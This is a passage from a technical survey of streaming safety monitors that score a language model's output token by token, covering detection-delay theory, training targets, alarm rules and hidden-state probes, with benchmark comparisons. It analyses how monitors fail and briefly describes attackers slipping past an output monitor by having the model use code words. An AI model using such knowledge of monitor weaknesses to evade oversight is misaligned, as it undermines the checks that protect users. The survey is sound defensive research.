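The divergence estimate seems fairly solid. The 3.5-nat figure assumes the 33 features are independent and normally distributed, which they aren't, but a method without that assumption gave 2.8 nats and a bound of 1.6 tokens.

The assumption that successive tokens are independent is more doubtful. Several features cover a window of tokens, so neighbouring tokens share much of their evidence, and the true minimum is probably higher than 1.3. The theory extends to dependent observations, for which Xie and colleagues replace the divergence with the average evidence that each observation adds given all the earlier ones. For the recurrent detector, whose scores stay correlated over about 22 tokens, the predicted delay is 126 tokens with the standard correction for correlation and 5.9 without it. Itkin regards both predictions as wrong because the observed delay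 is 11.5 tokens, and suggests that detection happens too quickly for the correction to apply. But 11.5 is an average over only the onsets that were caught, and the formulas predict an average over all onsets. When misses are included, the delay is 56 to 66 tokens, which lies between the two predictions.

Itkin's features may also depend on words the model hasn't written yet. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the same corpus and similar signals, computes source-support scores for whole sentences. If Itkin's features do the same, the score for a sentence's first token depends on the rest of the sentence, and a monitor running on live text would be slower than these results suggest.

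The theory also assumes that the change is permanent, but in RAGTruth it is usually brief. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* reports a median span of 5 tokens and a mean of 9.4, so more than half of the spans end before 11 tokens have passed. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) studies a version of the problem that seems closer to this situation, in which there are several episodes and an alarm counts as a success if it comes within a limited window after an onset. Itkin considers only the first onset in each response and leaves open how a detector should restart after a span ends.

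The evidence may not be spread evenly over the span either. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) measured how well simple signals, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token, separate hallucinated tokens from clean ones in RAGTruth responses from four models. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated token scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. It was close to 0.8 for the first token of a span and barely above 0.5 for later tokens. The museum sentence suggests why. The word "offering" was a guess, but "parking" is almost certain after "offering free valet", even though the claim is false.

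If most of the evidence comes with the first token, waiting for more helps little. Xie and colleagues note that the rule that judges each observation on its own has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs. That chance is still small here. With an AUROC of 0.8, a monitor that fires on 1% of clean tokens would catch about 13% of first tokens, assuming both kinds of token have normally distributed scores with equal spread. Snel and Oh found that the signal at the first token varies greatly between responses. Their result applies to uncertainty signals, but Itkin's richer features do seem to gain something from later tokens, since accumulating evidence shortened the delay by a few tokens.

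All these figures come from one corpus. The divergence, the span length and the bound could be quite different on other text.

### When the prompt gives the onset away

Lorden's bound also assumes that the text before the onset looks like any other clean text. With harmful content, this is often false. If a user openly asks for instructions to build a weapon, a monitor that reads the request can fire at the first token of the response and still almost never fire on ordinary conversations. Its average run length is then long, and its delay is zero or negative. The bound doesn't apply in this case because the text before the onset never followed the clean distribution.

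The bound applies only if the request and the opening of the response are indistinguishable from harmless ones, the harm starts at an identifiable token and continues long enough for evidence to accumulate, and the divergence is measured on harmful text rather than on RAGTruth. The bathroom example comes close to meeting these conditions, because nothing in a question about mould suggests that a dangerous mixture will follow. An attack that hides its purpose well might also come close. An openly harmful request does not, and neither does a response that is harmful from its first token, as nearly all the unsafe responses in the first-phase corpus of Lenin and colleagues were.

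Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, examines what different measures of delay assume about the cause of a change. Two common alternatives to Lorden's measure assume that the chance of a change does not depend on what the detector has observed so far. Lorden's measure allows any dependence and takes the worst case, so Moustakides prefers it when the observations help predict the change. But when they predict it well, the worst-case delay is a poor estimate of the average delay. Moustakides also warns that simulations which place the change at an arbitrary time favour procedures designed for changes that are independent of the observations. Test responses that join a harmful continuation to a separately generated safe opening may have the same weakness.

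Xie and colleagues give a formula for how much advance knowledge helps. Suppose that at each token, if the onset hasn't come yet, it comes with probability ρ, and that the detector may fire before the onset with probability at most α. The best average delay is then roughly

|ln α| / (*I* + *d*), with *d* = |ln(1 − ρ)|

where *I* is again the evidence per token, and the approximation improves as α shrinks. In RAGTruth, ρ is 0.0044, so *d* is negligible. If a request made the onset 50% likely at each token, *d* would be 0.69. With α at 1% and *I* at 0.78, the delay would fall from 5.9 tokens to 3.1.

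Hints can also appear in the response itself. De Negri and colleagues trained linear probes to warn of repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. They set the thresholds so that at most 5% of healthy validation responses would trigger an alarm. The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began on Apertus and Llama, but 44 to 108 tokens after it began on Mistral. Response length alone may partly explain the early alarms, because loops in Apertus and Llama usually begin after a healthy response would have ended.

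## Monitors that read the output text

Developers of a text monitor must decide what score a partial response should get and which pattern of scores should raise an alarm. Both decisions affect the detection delay.

### One pass, a score for every prefix

An operator could get a verdict after every token by running an ordinary moderation classifier again on each longer prefix, but the classifier would then process the early tokens hundreds of times. Streaming monitors avoid this by using causal models, in which the hidden state at token *t* depends only on the tokens up to *t*. A classifier attached to that state can judge the prefix that ends there. HaloGuard 2.0, the monitor that Lenin and colleagues built, adds one linear layer to a language model with 0.8 billion parameters:

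*p*<sub>t</sub> = softmax(*W h*<sub>t</sub> + *b*)<sub>unsafe</sub>

Here *h*<sub>t</sub> is the monitor's own hidden state after token *t*. The learned weights *W* and *b* turn its 1,024 numbers into two scores, one for safe and one for unsafe, and the softmax converts these into probabilities. The value *p*<sub>t</sub> estimates the probability that the response up to token *t* is unsafe. In training, one pass over a response gives a score for every prefix. In use, the monitor keeps its earlier states in memory and runs one step per new token.

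The streaming version of Qwen3Guard works the same way but has separate classifiers for the request and the response. It also has a third label, "controversial", for content that some operators would allow. In strict mode this label counts as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts as safe.

A classifier trained only on complete responses does badly on partial ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on complete responses from FineHarm and then ran it on growing prefixes. It still caught 98.4% of the harmful responses, but it let only 63.2% of the benign ones through, compared with 93.3% when it judged complete texts. These errors suggest that such classifiers are too quick to call a fragment harmful, whereas Li and colleagues had expected them to stop harmful output too late. SCM, a monitor of the same size that they trained on individual tokens, let 97.7% of the benign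 responses through and caught 97.2% of the harmful ones.

### From scores to an alarm

In another invented case, a user asks what became of a former member of the local choir, and the model gives away her home address:

> Maria left the choir in May. She shot a film about it and now lives at 14 Mill Lane.

Each word is again one token, and the onset is token 15, "lives". Suppose the monitor's scores stay below 0.4 except at these tokens:

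| Token | 8 "shot" | 15 "lives" | 16 "at" | 17 "14" | 18 "Mill" | 19 "Lane" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

When the alarm comes depends on the decision rule:

| Decision rule | Alarm | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.8 or more | 8, "shot" | false alarm |
| One token at 0.95 or more | 18, "Mill" | 3 |
| Three tokens at 0.5 or more, anywhere | 16, "at" | 1 |
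| Two tokens in a row at 0.5 or more | 16, "at" | 1 |
| One token at 0.975 or more, or two in a row at 0.7 or more | 17, "14" | 2 |

With a single threshold, one odd token can end the response. Lenin and colleagues found many false alarms of this kind, for example on "shoot" in a text about photography. A higher threshold prevents them but delays detection until the monitor's confidence is very high.

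SCM counts flagged tokens and raises the alarm at the *k*-th one. As *k* rises from 1 to 10, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) rises from about 0.84 to 0.98, and recall (the share of harmful responses caught) falls from about 0.99 to 0.91. The flagged tokens don't have to be neighbours and the count never resets, so in the example "shot" contributes to an alarm eight tokens later. False flags therefore add up in long responses. If each clean token independently has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, *k* = 3 interrupts about 12% of clean 120-token responses and 88% of clean 500-token ones. The benign responses in FineHarm average about 216 words, so a value of *k* that works there may be much too low for long answers.

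Qwen3Guard uses a two-token debounce, which Kavumba and colleagues adopted for StreamGuard. It requires two consecutive flagged tokens, so an isolated spike has no lasting effect. With the same rate of independent errors, the debounce would interrupt only about 5% of clean 500-token responses, although real errors tend to come in runs. It adds one token of delay when harm starts abruptly, and it can never fire on a one-token answer, such as "14" if the user had asked only for Maria's house number.

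Lenin and colleagues therefore required that any rule for their English monitor can flag a harmful response of one to three tokens. They chose the combination in the last row of the table, where the higher threshold covers short answers and the lower one covers harm that builds up gradually. They point out that rules requiring long runs of high scores do well on benchmarks because very short harmful answers are rare there. Even so, their multilingual monitor needs three high scores in a row, so it cannot flag an answer of one or two tokens.

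### What the monitor learns to predict

A monitor learns from responses in which every prefix has a target score. The main monitors use very different targets, as the choir example shows:

| Monitor | "choir" | "film" | "at" | "Lane" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Constitutional Classifiers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| StreamGuard | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

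For the table, we assume that Qwen3Guard's labelling procedure marks "14" as the first unsafe token, and that HaloGuard's pipeline joined a safe opening to a harmful continuation that starts at "and". The first three StreamGuard values are also invented.

**SCM** learns from the grammatical labels that Li and colleagues chose for FineHarm. "Film" gets a 1 because it is a noun in a harmful sentence, although there is nothing harmful about the film. To make up for such noise, a second classifier judges the whole response from the hidden state at its last token, and an extra term in the training loss ties the two together. If *c*<sub>hol</sub> is the score for the whole response and *c*<sub>tok</sub> is the highest score of any token, the term is

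*L*<sub>logic</sub> = −ln(1 − *c*<sub>hol</sub> + *c*<sub>hol</sub> · *c*<sub>tok</sub>)

The logic term of the loss is large when the response looks harmful but none of its tokens do. With a response score of 0.9 and a highest token score of 0.2, it is 1.27. If the highest token score rises to 0.95, it falls to 0.05. After training, the developers remove the whole-response classifier and keep the token scores. Without the logic term, macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses) fell from 97.5 to 96.1 for the 7-billion-parameter monitor and from 97.9 to 92.5 for the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor.

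Qwen3Guard's targets switch once from safe to unsafe, at the first unsafe token, and stay unsafe for every later token. HaloGuard's targets have the same form, but in its second training phase the onset is set by how the text was constructed. Lenin and colleagues also give tokens within 16 positions of a mid-response onset three to five times the normal weight, so that the monitor learns when to fire as well as whether to fire.

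**Constitutional Classifiers** give every prefix the label of the finished response. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes the monitors that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For a response with label *y* and *T* tokens, the main part of the loss is

Σ<sub>t=1…T</sub> BCE(*y*, *p*<sub>t</sub>)

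where BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability. It may seem odd to label "Maria" as harmful. But "Maria" also begins many harmless responses, and the monitor can't tell at that point which kind it is reading. The prediction that minimises the loss is the share of training responses with this prefix that turn out to be harmful.

That makes it a forecast, much like the expected harm that **StreamGuard** learns to predict. Kavumba and colleagues object that giving every prefix the final label would mark neutral openings such as "The" as unsafe, but with enough data the harmful and harmless examples average out. The more serious difference is that Kavumba and colleagues sample sixteen continuations for each prefix they label, while a training corpus usually contains only one continuation of any long prefix, so the corpus gives a far noisier target. The corpus may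 also contain a much larger share of harmful responses than real traffic, which pushes the forecasts up.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* treats such forecasts as errors. If a harmful and a harmless response share an opening, the ordinary loss pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5, although the opening itself is harmless. To correct this in a probe, the paper weights each token's loss by the exponential of its current log-odds of harm. A token with log-odds of −4 then counts about one three-thousandth as much as a token with log-odds of 4. A high score somewhere is enough for a harmful response, while any confident alarm on a harmless response incurs a large penalty. StreamGuard, however, defines the score by the text to come rather than the text so far, so 0.5 is correct for the opening if half of the likely continuations are harmful.

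Sharma and colleagues also adapted the training to the fact that a stopped response cannot resume. Later in training, the prediction at each token is the highest score so far, so a false spike like the one at "shot" counts as an error at every later token of a harmless response. Only the highest-scoring token then receives a training signal, which can make training unstable. They therefore began with the ordinary scores and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three quarters of training.

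### How early the alarms come

On average, SCM read 18% of a harmful response before flagging it. It stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. The harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is about 75 words. The figures don't show how many of those words came after the onset.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives a result that depends more directly on the onset. In nearly 86% of its 813 test responses, the first alarm fell inside the sentence annotators had marked. Detection was harder on 569 responses that also included the model's reasoning before its answer, where the monitor detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

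Kavumba and colleagues ran StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard on the same 813 responses. They measured false alarms on the safe responses in XSTest-Response, a test set with many harmless answers to dangerous-sounding questions.

| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
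| StreamGuard, 0.6 billion | 92.3% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion, strict | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |

The larger version of StreamGuard missed about 24 fewer of the 813 responses than Qwen3Guard, which accounts for all of StreamGuard's 22 additional on-time alarms. Each monitor was on time for about 97.5% of the responses it caught, so the comparison does not show that forecasting makes alarms faster.

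The smaller pair is the fairer test of the training method because both monitors use Qwen3 models of the same size, whereas the larger StreamGuard is a Llama model. The gap in misses is even wider for the smaller pair, though it may come partly from the training data, which differed along with the target. The false alarm rates are less precise than they look because XSTest-Response has only about 368 safe responses. A rate of 4.5% is about 17 interrupted answers.

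The test finds misses well but gives little evidence of whether a monitor detected the harm in the response. The marked sentence is the first in the response in 91% of cases, so an alarm triggered only by the request usually comes before that sentence ends and counts as on time.

### Alarms before the harm

When Fang and colleagues compared alarms with human-marked onsets, Qwen3Guard and SCM fired too early, while the team's own monitor, NExT-Guard, followed the onsets more closely. It uses a guard model that judges complete responses, and reads that guard's hidden states while the text streams in. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many features of which only a few are active at once, supplies the signals. For each feature *j*, Fang and colleagues compare its average activation μ and standard deviation σ on unsafe and safe examples:

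*s*<sub>j</sub> = (μ<sub>unsafe</sub> − μ<sub>safe</sub>) / (σ<sub>unsafe</sub> + σ<sub>safe</sub>)

They typically keep the 32 features with the highest values. A token's score is the sum of these features' activations, each multiplied by its *s*<sub>j</sub>. This method needs no token labels, so it can't learn to fire early from them.

NExT-Guard also had a higher average F1 than the best supervised streaming monitor on three sets of responses, 84.3 against 77.0. But the whole advantage comes from SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and the next-best monitor scored 63.7. On the other two sets, its average was slightly lower than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard's. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a monitor can work without token labels than that it works better without them.

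A monitor may fire early because it reacts to single words, correctly predicts what comes next, or relies on the request alone. Lenin and colleagues tested for reliance on the request with 332 matched pairs. Each pair has one request and two responses, one that turns harmful partway through and one that stays safe. A monitor handles a pair correctly if it fires only on the harmful response.

| Result for the base version of HaloGuard 2.0 | Share of pairs |
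|---|---|
| Fired on the harmful response only | 13.9% |
| Fired on both | 45.8% |
| Fired on neither | 40.4% |
| Fired on the safe response only | 0% |

Lenin and colleagues conclude from this, and from the median first alarm 40 tokens before the onset, that the monitor was judging the request. Part of their argument seems mistaken. They say that a monitor that read the responses would sometimes get a pair the wrong way round, and that this one never did. But a monitor that ignored the responses completely would have given both members of every pair the same verdict, and so got no pairs right. The 46 pairs this monitor got right, with none reversed, suggest that it used the responses a little, and correctly.

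The conclusion is still plausible because the monitor gave both responses the same verdict in the other 286 pairs. Shared vocabulary could explain some of these matches, since the two responses in a pair cover the same topic. But a measurement on an intermediate version of the monitor points more clearly to the request. At the first token of a safe response, when the monitor had read almost nothing besides the request, its average score was 0.59 for responses that later triggered a false alarm and 0.24 for those that didn't. In 37.4% of the false alarms, the monitor fired within the first three tokens.

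This happened because nearly all the unsafe training responses in the first phase were harmful from the first token. Labelling the onsets carefully therefore gave almost the same labels as putting the final label on every prefix. Few responses changed from safe to unsafe, and the monitor could reduce its loss by learning which requests tend to get harmful answers.

### Teaching the monitor to read the response

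Lenin and colleagues corrected this with a second training phase on 106,043 new responses. About half of the unsafe responses begin with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. Every safe response is paired with an unsafe one that answers the same request in similar words and at similar length, so the request no longer reveals the label.

Two failed attempts show why the twins matter. In the first, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. False alarms fell by half, but recall fell by 17 points because the monitor had begun to classify whole topics as safe. In the second, a different language model wrote each twin in a pair. The monitor then handled 88% of held-out pairs correctly, up from 13.9%, but its average F1 on six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The monitor had probably learned to recognise the two models' writing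 styles, so in the final data the same model writes both twins.

The second phase also had the side effect of compressing the monitor's scores, so that no single threshold separated safe from unsafe responses as well as before. Lenin and colleagues therefore averaged the weights of the base model and the corrected model, and released the result. The released model's average F1 over the six benchmarks (macro F1) is 83.6, compared with 72.8 for the base model.

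The averaging undoes part of the correction. The comparison below comes from an earlier round of training and uses the same decision rule for both models. Onset recall is the share of mid-response onsets that the monitor detects.

| Model, earlier training round | Macro F1 | Onset recall |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of base and corrected model | 81.0 | 47.6% |
| Corrected model alone | 76.3 | 72.6% |

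The averaged model missed more than half of the onsets. For a product that shows text as the model writes it, the corrected model could be the better choice despite its lower F1, as Lenin and colleagues suggest. Both columns need some caution. The onset test came from the same pipeline as the corrective data, which favours the corrected model. The benchmark scores also favour the project, because Lenin and colleagues used the monitor's errors on those six benchmarks to decide what corrective data to generate. They removed copies and near-copies of the test responses, but the new data still targets the weaknesses found on those benchmarks.

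The multilingual version of HaloGuard shows that a monitor's F1 indicates almost nothing about when it fires. Its main training set doesn't mark where unsafe content begins, so every unsafe response counts as unsafe from the first token. It still reaches an F1 of 83.1 across 17 languages, five points above the strongest other monitor tested on the same labels.

Hiding the request from the monitor would remove the shortcut, but it would also remove useful information. The output monitor of Sharma and colleagues read only the response, and attackers got past it by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. No monitor can decode such a substitution if the key is in a request it hasn't read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a replacement that reads the request and the response together. Attackers found two serious weaknesses in it in 226,000 attempts,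 compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older system. At the older rate, one would expect about four in 226,000 attempts, so the improvement could be partly due to luck. It could also be partly due to model size, since the new monitor was a larger model than the old output monitor.

### When an early alarm is right

Kavumba and colleagues would not count every alarm before the onset as a mistake. If a response begins "To build a bomb, first you must", it contains no instructions yet, but nearly all likely continuations do. Stopping there withholds nothing that the operator wanted to deliver. The human-marked onsets in the test by Fang and colleagues can't show whether such alarms are justified, because all 300 responses turned harmful. Judging the alarms also requires knowing how often the monitor fires on responses that begin the same way and stay safe.

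Kavumba and colleagues provide the best evidence for forecasting. They kept the model and data the same and changed only how they combined the harm scores of the sixteen sampled continuations. When they use the minimum score as the target, a prefix gets a high target only if every sampled continuation is harmful, which nearly requires the harm to have already happened.

| Target for each prefix | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
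|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least harmful continuation | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Average | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Most harmful continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

Moving from the minimum to the average raised the share of on-time alarms by ten points, and the difference in false alarms was within the variation between training runs. Some anticipation therefore seems to add almost no false alarms, at least on these test sets, but a monitor that reacts to the worst case interrupts noticeably more harmless answers.

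StreamGuard doesn't seem to get these results by judging the request. Lenin and colleagues identify XSTest-Response and WildGuardTest as the two benchmarks made up mostly of safe responses to harmful-sounding requests, where a monitor that judges the request should do worst. The base version of HaloGuard had F1 scores of 68.0 and 58.9 on them, compared with 89.9 and 77.8 for the larger StreamGuard and 87.5 and 77.0 for the larger Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard's early alarms are therefore more likely to come from keywords or anticipation than from the request alone.

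The accuracy of a forecast depends on its assumptions about the model that writes the response. Suppose one model complies with a certain harmful request 90% of the time and another complies 5% of the time. Before the first word, the expected harm is about 0.9 for the first model and 0.05 for the second. StreamGuard gives both the same score because it learned from continuations by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 rather than from the model it protects. If that score is high, most of its early alarms on the second model will interrupt refusals. This also limits what we can conclude from the matched pairs, because half of those responses are harmful by design, which is probably far more than a well-trained public model would produce.

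A monitor that accurately forecasts harm doesn't have to raise an alarm immediately. Suppose an operator considers it nine times as bad to let a harmful response through as to interrupt a safe one. If the monitor could decide only once, it should fire whenever the probability of harm exceeds 10%, but it can decide again after the next token, with more evidence. Waiting does no harm as long as the next tokens are harmless or the user can't see them yet. An alarm 40 tokens before the onset of harm is therefore hard to justify if the monitor could have reliably caught the harm at the onset.

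When the token-level monitor in FreoStream, a system built by Wang and colleagues, flags a response, a second process predicts how the response will continue and reasons about the full context. The system blocks the response only if this process also classifies it as unsafe. On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, FreoStream wrongly blocked an average of 7.2% of responses, compared with 28.4% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on which it is based. Without the reasoning step, the rate was 28.7%, so that step accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It also slightly raised the share of attacks that succeeded, from 12.0% to 12.5%, and it delays blocking, because the reasoning can run to 1,024 tokens and the model continues to write its response until the reasoning ends.

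## Monitors that read the model's hidden states

A separate moderation model has to process the response again. *Stop Early, Spend Less*, a paper on streaming moderation, equates this with doubling the cost of inference. A probe avoids most of the added cost because it reads vectors the model has already computed. Developers also hope that probes will fire earlier than text monitors, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the savings.

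### What a linear probe calculates

A linear probe reads the hidden state *h*<sub>t</sub> at one layer, which in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and computes

*p*<sub>t</sub> = σ(*w* · *h*<sub>t</sub> + *b*)

The function σ converts the sum to a probability. Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the language model does not change.

Suppose a model writes "The lighthouse was designed by Edwin Marsh" and has invented the name. To keep the arithmetic short, let the hidden state have three numbers, and let *w* = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and *b* = −2.

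| Token | Hidden state | Weighted sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "by" | (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| "Edwin" | (0.9, 0.4, 2.5) | 1.1 | 0.75 |

The model uses the state at "by" to choose the next token, so the probe can score "by" before the model generates "Edwin". That state already makes "Edwin" probable, and it may also reflect that the model lacks reliable information about the architect. A text monitor at the same point has only "The lighthouse was designed by", which contains nothing to flag.

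Hidden states can carry information about more than the next token. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B to predict tokens two or more positions ahead, and at some layers matched the model's own predictions more than 48% of the time. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) used a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token in Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether the model would refuse. On prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, the probe made a confident prediction in 83% of cases, and over 90% of those predictions were correct. Such predictions are limited because the software usually picks tokens at random from the model's probabilities. If a safe and an unsafe continuation are equally likely, a monitor cannot tell from the hidden state which one will be picked.

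### Three claims about the same score

When a probe gives a high score, it may have recognised a harmful request, predicted harm that the model has yet to write, or detected harm in the text so far. Papers often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for the others. Three kinds of conversation tell them apart:

| What the probe does | Harmful request, refused | Harmful request, answered | Harmless request, harmful answer |
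|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the request | fires | fires before the response | silent |
| Predicts harm | silent | fires before the onset | fires before the onset |
| Detects written harm | silent | fires at or after the onset | fires at or after the onset |

Ashok and May's result fits the first row as well as the second. They instructed the model to refuse malicious prompts, so a probe that only recognised malice would also have predicted most refusals.

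In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a probe, a small neural network, on the last hidden state of each text in Llama 3.1 8B. It reached F1 scores of 99% on the plainly worded part of WildJailbreak, which excludes the dataset's disguised attacks, and 83% to 84% on two other datasets. They list early termination as an advantage because probes can flag harmful content during generation, but their experiments don't support this claim, since they never ran the probe while the model was writing.

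The label has to come from the response to test prediction. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had two models answer prompts from five safety datasets and kept the responses on which three judge models agreed. ForeSight uses the hidden states right after the first response token to predict the judges' verdict on the finished text. On Llama 3.1 8B, its F1 ranged from 64 to 79 across the datasets. It beat every other method tested on four of the five, including guard models given the request and the first ten tokens.

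This is real evidence of prediction, but the signal may be specific to each dataset. When Wang and colleagues trained ForeSight on one dataset and tested it on the other four, its average F1 on Llama was 42 to 59, compared with roughly 40 for always giving the more common answer. The results on the second model, Qwen3-8B, are weaker than they look, because ForeSight's F1 of 83 on the HarmEval dataset depends on a single harmful response among 94. This count follows from the published accuracy and F1, which are possible only if ForeSight caught that one response and raised one false alarm.

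### A memory for risk

A linear probe judges each token's state separately. Kelp, which Li and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *PlugGuard*, carries a memory from token to token instead. It first compresses the hidden states to a shorter vector. From that vector and the old memory *s*<sub>t−1</sub>, it computes a proposed new memory *c*<sub>t</sub> and a gate *z* between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

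*s*′<sub>t</sub> = (1 − *z*) · *s*<sub>t−1</sub> + *z* · *c*<sub>t</sub>

If one number in the memory is 0.2 and the proposal is 0.9, a gate of 0.1 raises the number to 0.27, and a gate of 0.8 raises it to 0.76. Kelp can therefore react quickly to a clear sign of harm and slowly to a doubtful one. A second gate controls how much of the old memory goes into the proposal. The memory starts from a summary of the user's request, and at each token a linear layer converts the memory to a risk score.

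Up to this point, Kelp is close to a standard recurrent network. Its extra step is an extrapolation that pushes the memory a little further in the direction it has just moved:

*s*<sub>t</sub> = *s*′<sub>t</sub> + Δ · (*s*′<sub>t</sub> − *s*<sub>t−1</sub>)

Li and colleagues describe this as anticipating rising risk. But in use, Δ is 1/2048, so each change in the memory grows by about 0.05%. Any early warning from Kelp must come from the hidden states and the training.

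The training needs only one label per response, harmful or harmless. Its loss has three parts:

- The first ten tokens should score as safe, and the last ten should match the label of the response.
- Every change in the score from one token to the next costs something, so the score should have few ups and downs.
- A fall in the harm score costs extra, so risk should stay high once it has risen.

Together they favour a safe start and, in a harmful response, a harmful end, which suits the late onsets that Li and colleagues found in their data. But nothing in the loss marks the onset, so Kelp isn't trained to fire there. If the score rises once from 0 to 1 between the two ends, the second and third parts of the loss are the same wherever it rises. A monitor could classify the request, keep its score at 0 for ten tokens and fire at the eleventh with almost no penalty. Kelp can't be relying on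 the request alone, though, because it would then raise a false alarm on every refusal of a harmful request.

Li and colleagues tested it on responses that the monitored models had written themselves, to text prompts (WildGuard and S-Eval) and to prompts with images (MMSafetyBench and FigStep). The F1 scores below count a response as flagged if an alarm came at any point:

| Monitor | WildGuard | S-Eval | MMSafetyBench | FigStep | Average |
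|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelp | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.841 |
| ShieldGemma 2, fine-tuned | 0.798 | 0.881 | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| RoBERTa | 0.766 | 0.876 | 0.770 | 0.786 | 0.799 |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned | 0.888 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.760 | 0.794 |
| DSA:PLR | 0.498 | 0.784 | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.684 |

DSA:PLR is a probe that reads one token's state at a time, and the other three rivals read text. Kelp's F1 is 15.61% higher than the previous best according to the original abstract, and 22.80% higher according to the ICML abstract. Both numbers appear to describe Kelp's lead over DSA:PLR, the first in percentage points and the second relative to DSA:PLR's score. Kelp's lead over text monitors trained on the same benchmark is much smaller, about two points over ShieldGemma 2 and four over RoBERTa, a small text classifier from 2019. Kelp does have a clear advantage in speed,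 adding 0.43 seconds to the 22.7 seconds that Qwen3-8B needed for 1,024 tokens.

The memory and the loss work well only together. On WildGuard, a simple probe scored 0.50. Adding only the memory raised this to 0.51, adding only the loss lowered it to 0.41, and adding both raised it to 0.83. Because a single token can trigger an alarm, it seems that the memory's scores stay steady enough only with the loss, and that the loss helps only in a monitor with memory.

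In another test on WildGuard prompts, Kelp cut the share of harmful responses from 16.5% to 2.0%, so it missed about one harmful response in eight. A refusal replaced each flagged response in full, though a user watching a stream would already have read part of it. Li and colleagues don't report the delay in tokens, but they give a single example of the desired pattern, a response in which Kelp's score stays below 0.5 during an opening disclaimer, climbs to 0.8 as the plan takes shape, and passes 0.9 at the concrete instructions for an attack.

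### Labels that look sixteen tokens ahead

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor with an explicitly anticipatory training signal. It takes onsets *o* from FineHarm, the dataset behind SCM, and labels each token *t* like this:

label = 1 if 0 ≤ *o* − *t* ≤ 16, otherwise 0

If the harm starts at token 50, tokens 34 to 50 get a 1. A linear probe trained on these labels produces a hazard score *f*<sub>t</sub> for harm that is about to begin. Two more linear probes correct it. The support score *c*<sub>t</sub> is high for supportive or calming text, which can be emotional without being unsafe. The residual score *r*<sub>t</sub> measures how far the response has drifted from the prompt in a direction that separates unsafe from safe answers to the same prompt. The monitor combines and smooths them:

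*g*<sub>t</sub> = *f*<sub>t</sub> − α*c*<sub>t</sub> + β*r*<sub>t</sub>

*m*<sub>t</sub> = 0.3*g*<sub>t</sub> + 0.7*m*<sub>t−1</sub>

It raises an alarm when *m*<sub>t</sub> reaches a threshold. The three probes have only 387 trainable numbers between them.

The main test is on implicit harm, such as bad advice in a friendly tone. With Qwen3-8B, AERIC had an AUROC of 0.714 on the dialogue dataset DiaSafety and 0.858 on Harmful Advice, compared with 0.683 and 0.822 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard monitor. The confidence intervals overlap on both datasets, so the improvement is plausible but not certain. Most of the gain on Harmful Advice came from the support score, which raised the AUROC from 0.687 with the hazard score alone to 0.843.

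More importantly, this test measures whether the monitor detects harm already written, not whether it anticipates harm. *AERIC* uses the smoothed score at the end of the completed response, and with these smoothing weights the last ten tokens account for 97% of that score. Also, other models wrote the responses, so Qwen3-8B's hidden states could contain predictions about the text but no plan for it.

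In a separate experiment on prompts that openly ask for harmful content, AERIC withholds 23.5 to 41.9 answer tokens on average, depending on the model and the prompts. These are the tokens that would have followed the alarm if generation had continued, so the count does not measure how early or late the alarm came relative to the onset of harm. For example, if a response would have run to 120 tokens, the harm starts at token 20, and the alarm comes at token 80, the monitor withholds 40 tokens but is 60 tokens late. The prompt sets have no marked onsets, so nobody can convert the published figures into delays.

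### Invented names and dates

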